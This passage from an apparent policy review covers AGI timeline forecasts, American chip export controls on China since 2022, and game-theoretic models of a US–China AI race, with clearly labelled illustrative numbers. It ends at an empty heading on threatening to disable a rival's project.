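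Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. The companies' figures deserve some weight because they make the companies' own products look weaker than the benchmarks do.

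If real-world horizons also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give better models harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as the models improved.

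Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause at Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The economists left open how much of the gain came from AI.

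This evidence goes out of date quickly. In a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the tools. A government that relied on that result in late 2026 would be judging tools that few people still use. More recent evidence supports a fairly confident judgement that AI now speeds up the parts of research that a computer can check. It does not yet show that AI can choose what to research, and forecasts that transformative AI will arrive very early depend on that ability.

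### The spread of forecasts

Much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from forecasting different things.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | What has to arrive | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Models at Nobel laureate level in several fields | 2027 or early 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, late 2025 | AGI; the project's model uses AI as good as the best professionals at virtually all intellectual tasks | around 2030 |
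| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI under the site's own rules, an easier test than most | about 2033 (median) |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 (50% chance) |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 (50% chance) |

The last two rows come from the same survey, led by Katja Grace. Respondents expected full automation 69 years later than machines that can do every task better than people. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap, so the answers probably depend heavily on how the question is worded.

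The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of experts about the effects of AI as well as when it will arrive. In results from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed much more on details. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

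Sarma and colleagues think the shift toward earlier dates is the most reliable thing about these forecasts. The median on Metaculus was about 2070 in 2020. The researchers' date for machines that outperform people moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Kokotajlo's forecast moved the other way in late 2025, from about 2027 to about 2030, but that is still much earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before. Sarma and colleagues take the agreement between methods as a sign that the shift is real. That seems right, but the methods are less independent than they look, because forecasters react to the same new models and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, share social networks and incentives.

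Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. An analysis of 95 predictions found that experts did no better than amateurs, and that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the forecast. On narrower questions with clear answers, forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with proven records on other questions) expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Naam's figures suggest that some recent forecasts overestimated AI's progress on real work.

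These are private forecasts. The closest thing to a policy estimate in the review is an independent European assessment, which concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Sarma and colleagues used no classified material, so their review cannot show what dates intelligence agencies expect. An agency might know more about a rival's secret projects, but it would be just as unsure what the benchmarks mean.

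### Two forecasts in the timing model

A government can choose a response without settling these disagreements. Suppose it is considering a testing service that would take three years to build, with trained inspectors, secure laboratories and a legal right to examine the most capable AI systems before their release. The government can compare the forecasts using the timing model from the first section, with F(t) redefined as the chance that anyone has the capability within t years, because the service would be needed whoever built the system.

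Calculating F from a forecast's median requires an assumption, here that the chance of arrival is the same each year until it happens. A median four years away, close to Kokotajlo's date, then gives roughly 40% within three years and 50% within four. A median 20 years away, close to the researchers' 2047, gives about 10% and 13%. The table also includes a very early forecast, with assumed figures of 90% and 93%, for someone who takes Amodei's date almost at face value. As before, being late costs 100, waiting a year saves 4, and a hedge that costs 1 shortens the response by a year.

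| Forecast | Late if committed now | Late if committed next year | Net cost of committing now | Net cost of waiting | Net cost of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | 90% | 93% | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Median around 2030 | 40% | 50% | 40 | 46 | 37 |
| Median around 2047 | 10% | 13% | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The choice between committing now and waiting depends on the forecast. With a median around 2030, a year's delay adds 10 to the expected loss, so the government should commit now. With a median around 2047, it adds only 3, so waiting is slightly better. But the two forecasts lead to different choices only if a year's waiting saves between 3 and 10. If it saves 1, because the service is cheap and useful anyway, the government should commit now under either forecast. Waiting is better under both if it saves 12, because the service is expensive or would block useful products. The hedge is the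 best option in every row, as long as it really shortens the response by a year.

A government can also be unsure which forecast to believe. If it gives the 2030 forecast a one in seven chance and the 2047 forecast six in seven, the expected loss from a year's delay is 10 × 1/7 + 3 × 6/7 = 4, which equals the gain from waiting. If it gives the 2030 forecast any higher chance, committing now is better, even if it still thinks the later date is several times as likely.

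Under the very early forecast, waiting is the better choice in the model because the response is too slow, as it was when the bomb was nearly ready. A government that believed this forecast would need a faster response, such as an order to secure existing AI models against theft. If that took a year, and the chance of transformative AI arriving was 45% within one year and 80% within two, delaying the order by a year would raise the expected loss by 35.

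The model's main weakness is its focus on AGI as the event to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could become dangerous in hacking or biology well before it is generally intelligent. Those earlier dates matter more for a testing service, so someone who expects AGI in 2047 may still have good reason to want inspectors in 2029.

### Acting without a consensus

Sarma and colleagues draw much the same lesson without a formula. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the review recommends treating early AGI in the same way. Experts with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions, so a government that waits for them to agree may wait until AGI has arrived. (The review has its own connection to the subject. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted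 most of its text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

The review does not conclude that governments should assume the earliest date. If they prepare too soon, they may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or block useful defensive tools. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. Fear of catastrophe can also justify almost any amount of spending if nobody sets a limit.

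The review recommends matching the timing of a response to the kind of policy. Governments should time security measures to when a dangerous capability first exists, even if only inside the company that built it, and plan for the earlier of the plausible dates. They should keep supporting research, skilled people and infrastructure regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, because adoption usually takes longer than invention. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to get the full benefit of electricity. But the review warns that governments need years to set up retraining and unemployment schemes, and that AI may spread much faster than electric motors did, so even the policies that can wait need a hedge now.

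The review also recommends concrete triggers for reconsidering the assumption that AGI is far off, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Elsewhere it warns against tripwires that would set off a response automatically, because the meaning of a milestone is hard to judge in advance. A trigger that only forces a reassessment avoids most of that problem, and the Manhattan Project had no such trigger in 1944.

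The trigger still has to specify how to measure the event. One possible threshold is 80% success on projects that take 80 hours, or two working weeks. If AI's time horizon starts at METR's early-2026 figure of four hours and doubles every four months, it would reach 80 hours in about 17 months, in the second half of 2027. If it starts at the 16 minutes that Naam calculates for OpenAI's real tasks, it would take about 33 months, until the middle of 2029. It would take longer still if real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, as he argues.

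## American chip export controls since 2022: acting before the danger is proved

The United States had no agreed forecast or trigger when it began denying China the means to build advanced AI. On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips. American companies design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Nobody had shown that it was possible to build AI able to do most human intellectual work, but China could have bought the chips while the government waited for proof.

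### "As large of a lead as possible"

President Biden's national security adviser had announced a change of policy three weeks earlier. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, on which so many other technologies depend. Having a much better chip would therefore no longer make an old one safe to sell, as it had under the sliding scale. He also said that year's restrictions on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

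The official reasons for the controls were narrower. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) argued that China was already using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, also noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Because it could cite existing military and surveillance uses, the bureau did not have to predict AGI to justify the rule. But restricting the chips also holds back whatever AI China could later build with them.

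The bureau restricted the chips, computers containing them, parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for advanced chip factories. Americans needed a licence to help such factories, and the rule also covered some foreign products made with American technology. The bureau would presume denial for most licence applications. It restricted types of product because China was merging civilian and military research, which made it hard for a seller to know how a buyer would use a chip.

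The controls seem to be only a partial hedge. They cost the government little and it can repeal them quickly, but repeal would not undo China's response, such as new factories or a decision never to depend on American chips again.

### Four years of revisions

The first rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, slowed the links and kept selling.

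| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict chips with both high processing power and fast links | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Drop the test of link speed | Sales of both chips stop; Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Require a licence for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | Allow the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages its companies from buying it |
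| January 2026 | Consider H200 sales case by case | Few chips arrive before August |
| November 2026 | Restrict overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Beijing threatens countermeasures but holds back |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Under the conditions of sale listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government took a 25% tariff. The decision largely restored the sliding scale. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Washington never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation in between. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile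 truce* (2026) reports that President Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, when the chips are no longer the most advanced.

Chips were slow to arrive after approval. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer could have up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped, without explaining why.

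By then some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, and several large companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would pay for 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high. In both cases, Beijing rather than Washington was keeping most of the approved chips out of China.

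The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips that never enter China. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

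This rule may be vulnerable to a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it authority over the practice. Congress had not passed the bill, so a company challenging the rule could cite the bureau's earlier position.

### Why the effect comes late and wears off

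A ban on sales leaves a rival with the chips it already owns. Those chips matter less each year, because new chips are better and leading companies use far more of them. The ban also gives the rival's own chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. The controls should therefore have little effect at first, have the most effect after several years, and then weaken as the rival's industry grows.

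A toy model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that without controls China's total computing power would double every year. At the end of any year, half of it would then be in chips bought that year. Let R(t) be China's actual computing power in year t as a share of what it would have had without controls, and let f(t) be the share of that year's new computing power that it still gets, from its own factories, permitted sales or smuggling. Then

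R(t) = [R(t − 1) + f(t)] / 2

Suppose f is 80% in 2023, while weaker versions remain on sale, and 30% in each year from 2024 to 2027. It then rises by 15 points a year until it levels off at 120%, because China has built a larger chip industry than it would have had without the controls.

| Transformative AI arrives in | New computing power that year | Total computing power | Effect on China's position |
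|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (early) | 80% | 90% | 2 months behind |
| 2027 (middle) | 30% | 34% | 19 months behind |
| 2034 (late) | 120% | 113% | 2 months ahead |

The last column expresses the shortfall in computing power as a delay. A country with 34% of the computing power it would otherwise have had is 19 months behind where it would have been.

If the capability arrives early, the controls barely matter. They matter most if it arrives in the middle period, and they slightly help China if it arrives late. In this example the window closes in 2033, so a forecast with a median around 2030 puts the most likely dates inside it, while one with a median around 2047 does not.

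The model also shows why the government had to act early. If it had imposed the same controls at the end of 2026, after several years of startling progress in AI, China would still have 90% of its computing power in 2027.

The gain in the middle case is much larger than the loss in the late one. If AI were certain to arrive in either 2027 or 2034, the controls would add to the expected American lead as long as 2027 had at least about a one-in-ten chance. The late loss also depends on the controls eventually leaving China with more chips than free trade would have. If f levels off at 80%, China is still four months behind in 2034. But the calculation leaves out lost sales, retaliation and foreign customers who switch to Chinese chips.

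How much weight a government should give the later years depends on the kind of race. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which either side can fall behind and recover. In a definite race, only each side's position when the capability arrives matters, so a temporary advantage at that moment could be worth almost any later setback. They think the AI race is indefinite. If so, the government also has to consider the years after its advantage ends.

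### Chinese chips

The best evidence that the window is still open is that China struggles to make advanced chips in quantity. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Private estimates were higher. Some of Huawei's supply also relied on processor dies that TSMC had already made. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies for Huawei's chips, through companies that hid the real buyer. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would equal three years of Huawei's output at Kessler's figure, and each is more powerful than Huawei's 2025 chip.

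Chinese state media point to the country's growing chip factories. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, raised its monthly capacity by about a tenth in a year, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers. But that total covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about the most advanced ones. An industry expert quoted in the article says the best lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, remain a bottleneck. The only company that makes the most advanced type is Dutch, and the Netherlands has never let it sell one to China.

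Chinese chips are more competitive at running finished models (inference) than at training new ones. An analyst told Global Times that chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many inference tasks, and open-source software now lets DeepSeek's V4-Pro model run on several Huawei chips. So the controls may lose their effect sooner on companies that want to use AI than on those that want to build the best models.

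### DeepSeek and the gap between models

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and that the final run cost about $5.6 million. A month later its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed.

Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, to comply with the first rule, and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of the gap in that rule, and of how long old chips remain useful, than of the effect of the tighter rule that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His company's efficient methods show that a shortage of chips can be partly overcome, but American companies can copy published methods and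 run them on more chips.

Early in 2026, Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models on its capabilities index and found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Unless China would have been ahead without the controls, they cannot have delayed its models by more than this gap. The controls probably account for only part of it, since American laboratories also had more money and an earlier start. The toy model's figure of 17 months for 2026 is therefore too high as an estimate of the delay to Chinese models. Research ideas cross borders, and Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

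Tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027, according to a CNBC report cited by Global Times. The newspaper also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert, who expects the gap to last for quite some time because large training clusters cost so much. Chinese state media have little reason to exaggerate China's weakness, so this admission deserves some weight.

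### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that chips were being diverted. On 1 December 2026 he acknowledged to House committees that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, according to a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to anyone it expected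 to divert them.

Renting is probably a larger problem than smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, another research institute in Washington, forecast that overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites both estimates. If the United States closed both routes completely, China would lose about 40% of its advanced computing power. With computing power doubling every year, that would set it back about nine months. No government could close both routes completely, but even half that delay would be large compared with a seven-month gap.

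Licensed sales need checking too. A New York Times investigation found an empty building at the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix (summarised in Cybernews, *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*). New Matrix's owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions.

### Too early, too late or badly designed?

Huang argues that banning sales was a mistake from the start. He says Chinese companies will come to depend on American chips if they can buy them, while a ban forces Chinese chipmakers to improve. Nvidia clearly stands to gain from sales to China, a market he puts at $50 billion. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets his case against that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposes the sales. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that China was several years behind in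 mass-producing advanced chips and that the critical period for AI probably fell within those years. He also has an interest in the outcome, because Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens Huang's case for renewed sales. China had subsidised its chip industry for years before 2022, and when Washington offered a much better chip than Huawei could supply in quantity, Beijing kept most H200s out. Renewed sales would therefore be unlikely to restore dependence on Nvidia. Huang could plausibly reply that the controls led Beijing to distrust American supplies, but that is an argument against having started the controls, and it gives little reason to expect that lifting them now would help.

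Early action also provoked retaliation. In December 2024, after another round of American restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. It has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and could bring it back by letting the suspension lapse. War is a less likely but much graver danger. Prasad and Welch warn that China might attack Taiwan if it briefly drew level in AI and expected to fall behind again. They use this to argue for a larger American lead. But one of their examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected its dependence on America to grow. Controls that widen the gap every year could give China's leaders a similar reason to attack.

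There is better evidence for the opposite complaint, that the United States acted too late. The government let Nvidia sell China chips with slower interconnects for almost a year, and it left chip rental largely unrestricted for four years. Chinese factories bought foreign equipment heavily in 2023, before Dutch and Japanese restrictions took full effect. Defenders of the slower approach can reply that each extension needed evidence of evasion and the cooperation of allies. However, Nvidia announced the A800, one of the slower chips, within weeks of the first rule, so officials did not need a year to learn that the rule had a gap.

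Some officials think the United States should sell chips but withhold the machines that make them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead. Kessler has defended H200 sales as good for American technology. The combination could work if Chinese factories are held back more by a shortage of machines than of customers, because imported chips would then have little effect on Chinese output. But then the sales would also do little to slow Chinese chipmakers, the benefit Huang promises, while giving Chinese AI companies more computing power during the window.

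The reversals are the hardest part of the policy to defend. Each ban gave Chinese companies a reason to support domestic suppliers, and each relaxation let them buy better chips in the years when going without would have hurt most. A steady ban would have made more sense if the government expected transformative AI soon, and steady sales if it expected the technology to be decades away. Even a steady ban would only have slowed China, so a government determined to stop it would have to consider stronger measures, such as sabotage.

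## Proposals for a state AI sprint and for stopping a rival's

Chip controls can slow China down, but some Americans want their government to go further. One proposal is to beat China to AGI with a state-backed sprint. Another is to threaten to disable any rival project that comes close to a decisive advantage. A sprint makes sense only if AGI is near enough to reach, and the threat works only if a government can tell when a rival is close to such an advantage.

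### The case for a sprint

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He reasoned that larger machines and better methods had together increased the effective computing power behind the best models about tenfold each year. If that continued, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, fit a decade of progress into a year or less, and reach superintelligence. He thought a country even a year or two ahead at that point could overwhelm any other militarily.

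Aschenbrenner did not believe that start-ups could protect such systems from Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028. He also presented the sprint as the safer course. A country two years ahead can spend six months making its systems safe, but a country two months ahead cannot. Once the American lead was beyond doubt, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. (Aschenbrenner has since run an investment fund that bets on AI, so he gains if people believe him.)

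That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and their supplies would get the Pentagon's highest priority rating, much as the bomb programme did in September 1942. The commission gave no budget, completion date or way to tell whether the problem was ready for a sprint.

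Aschenbrenner at least gave a date, 2027, and a mechanism that others can check. The date has not yet been proved wrong. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with his mechanism, but nobody has shown that AI can choose what to research, which his argument requires.

Extra funding is the weakest reason for a state sprint. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, a sprint would add about $125 billion a year to the more than $300 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2025. If the companies' annual spending grows by half each year (an assumed rate), it will rise by that much in about ten months without government help. A government could contribute more by guarding secrets and getting power plants built quickly. It could also merge the laboratories, but that might reduce the number of approaches they try, and the Manhattan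 Project succeeded partly because it pursued several at once.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and automated experiments, and hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. By July 2026 the programme had more than $5 billion in commitments.

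The Genesis Mission is a program to use AI in fields such as energy and materials, not a sprint to AGI. Companies supply many of the models, and five billion dollars would pay for only about two weeks of a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The mission might serve as a hedge, because it gives the government computers, contracts and experienced staff that a later sprint would need. But a Chinese official who reads the executive order and not the budget could easily mistake the mission for the start of a sprint.

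### What the Manhattan comparison is worth

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works stress that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear bomb is one kind of weapon. They also stress that private companies lead AI development, that software is hard to detect, and that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

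These differences weaken the case for copying the Manhattan Project. The July 1945 test showed that the bomb worked, but no single test will show that AGI has arrived. AI that fell short of the commission's definition could still transform warfare, so a project aimed at AGI might produce dangerous systems well before it reached its official goal. A lead in AI is also easier to steal. Soviet spies could copy a bomb design but not the plants needed to build the bomb. A finished AI model is a file, and a thief who copies it needs only enough chips to run it.

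Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful as a vocabulary for strategic competition, as a warning about what failed, and as a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One warning applies to Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal from a position of strength. The United States tried this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. According to a study Hatz cites, the Soviets rejected it because they thought it would cement American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable. The Soviets built their own bomb even though the United States had a complete monopoly in 1946, which counts against a reply Aschenbrenner could make, that a bigger lead would leave China no choice.

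The other warning is that the sprint of 1942–1945 was against a rival that had decided not to race. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that may not mean building AGI first. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) mention evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy while the United States concentrates on the most advanced models. It would be worth finding out whether this is true before Congress funded a sprint.

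### When racing is a dilemma

Abraham and colleagues describe the decision to race as a game between two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. One country gets AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B from using the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs are reduced by c to account for the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

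A country that accelerates while its rival does not therefore gains

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and pays c. The table gives one country's expected payoff for invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%, which make the gain from accelerating alone 20.

| This country | Its rival | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 | Danger costs 30 if one accelerates, 55 if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 60 | 60 | 60 |
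| Accelerates | Normal pace | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Normal pace | Accelerates | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 | 5 |

When the danger lowers payoffs by 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival keeps a normal pace, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. In this prisoner's dilemma, both accelerate and get 50, although both would have had 60 at a normal pace, with the same even odds of winning.

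When the loss from the danger (c) is 30, a normal pace is the best choice if the rival also keeps to one, but accelerating is still better if the rival accelerates. A country should therefore hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. (In general, the threshold is the gain from accelerating alone divided by c, here 20/30.) An inspection system that raised its confidence from 60% to 70% would lead it to hold back, even if nobody's view of the technology changed.

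The last column drops the model's assumption that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one. If the second project adds enough danger, a normal pace is best whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues list this change as a possible extension. It seems more realistic than their basic version, because two hurried projects have two chances to go wrong.

They also analyze a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and the danger amounts to a loss of 10, a normal pace is stable as long as it earns a country about 1.1 more per year than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn 10 more. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer, which is also when the danger is greatest.

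In the model, accelerating changes who gets AGI and how dangerous it is, but not when it arrives. This is a limitation because a real sprint would presumably bring AGI forward, leaving less time to make it safe or negotiate.

The result depends mostly on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference is enormous, which makes the race a dilemma unless the danger is enormous too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a nuclear-armed loser would still be safe from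 invasion. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries better prepared for accidents and disruption could do better in the long run than a country that got there first. Both arguments imply a higher B, which makes racing less attractive.

### When safety work backfires

In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some of his colleagues were still uneasy when they tested the bomb in July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) begins with this story and examines when competing countries will use a technology before they understand it.

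In the model, two countries each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has some chance of moving up a level. A country can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or (from level 2) use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both countries. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. Enmity, e, is how bad it would be to lose to this particular rival. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

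In the model, safety research can increase the danger. In one example, e is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it. If the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20%, evenly matched rivals at level 2 can settle on the weaker one. If it is below about 17%, they use the most powerful version at every stage. Researchers who cut its risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both countries to swap a 5% risk for a 16% one. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the countries are already using the most powerful version.

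A modest improvement in safety may not make a sprint safe, since it may persuade a government to deploy. This is not a good argument against safety research in general, because making the powerful version safer is more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would use it anyway.

Their other main result is that the danger can rise or fall when the country behind catches up. Hatz takes the model to show that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, but this is true only under some conditions. If enmity is moderate, or the country behind has little chance of winning with what it has, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the country behind has a real chance, it gambles on technology it barely understands, and the leader may hurry to finish first. The danger then falls if the country behind catches up, because it can use a version it understands better.

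China looks more like a laggard that could still catch up than one with no hope, since its models are about seven months behind on average. If enmity is high, a sprint that stretched the American lead to a year could increase the danger, because China would be more desperate but might still have a chance. If the lead were much longer, China might give up. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety omits how the country behind would react. In the model, a longer lead can increase or reduce the danger, but lower enmity never increases it.

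### How long a lead would last

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. This limits how long a company or country can keep an advantage, because anyone, including a government that has built no models, can download and run an open one.

The estimate probably understates the real lead. It compares scores on public tests, which developers can train their models to pass. It also measures the lead from a closed model's release, although the company may have used the model internally for months. If a company withheld its best model for six months, its lead over open models would be nine months rather than three. A secret sprint would lengthen the lead in the same way, unless someone stole the model.

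A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI speeds up research. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. A country seven months ahead of its rival then has AI that can do tasks about 3.4 times as long. If faster research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead means tasks about 11 times as long. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) relies on this effect to dismiss the objection that the United States and China are only months apart.

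But if the rival can follow the same path, it still reaches each stage seven months later, however fast the leader is moving. To make its advantage permanent, the leader has to use those months to stop the rival, which means inventing, building and deploying weapons that work against a nuclear power. That would be hard to do in seven months, even with superhuman scientists, because factories and tests take time. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after Hiroshima and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A short lead in AI is therefore more likely to be temporary than decisive, but China's leaders can't be sure of that, and they may act as if the worst case were true.

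### Threatening to disable a rival's project

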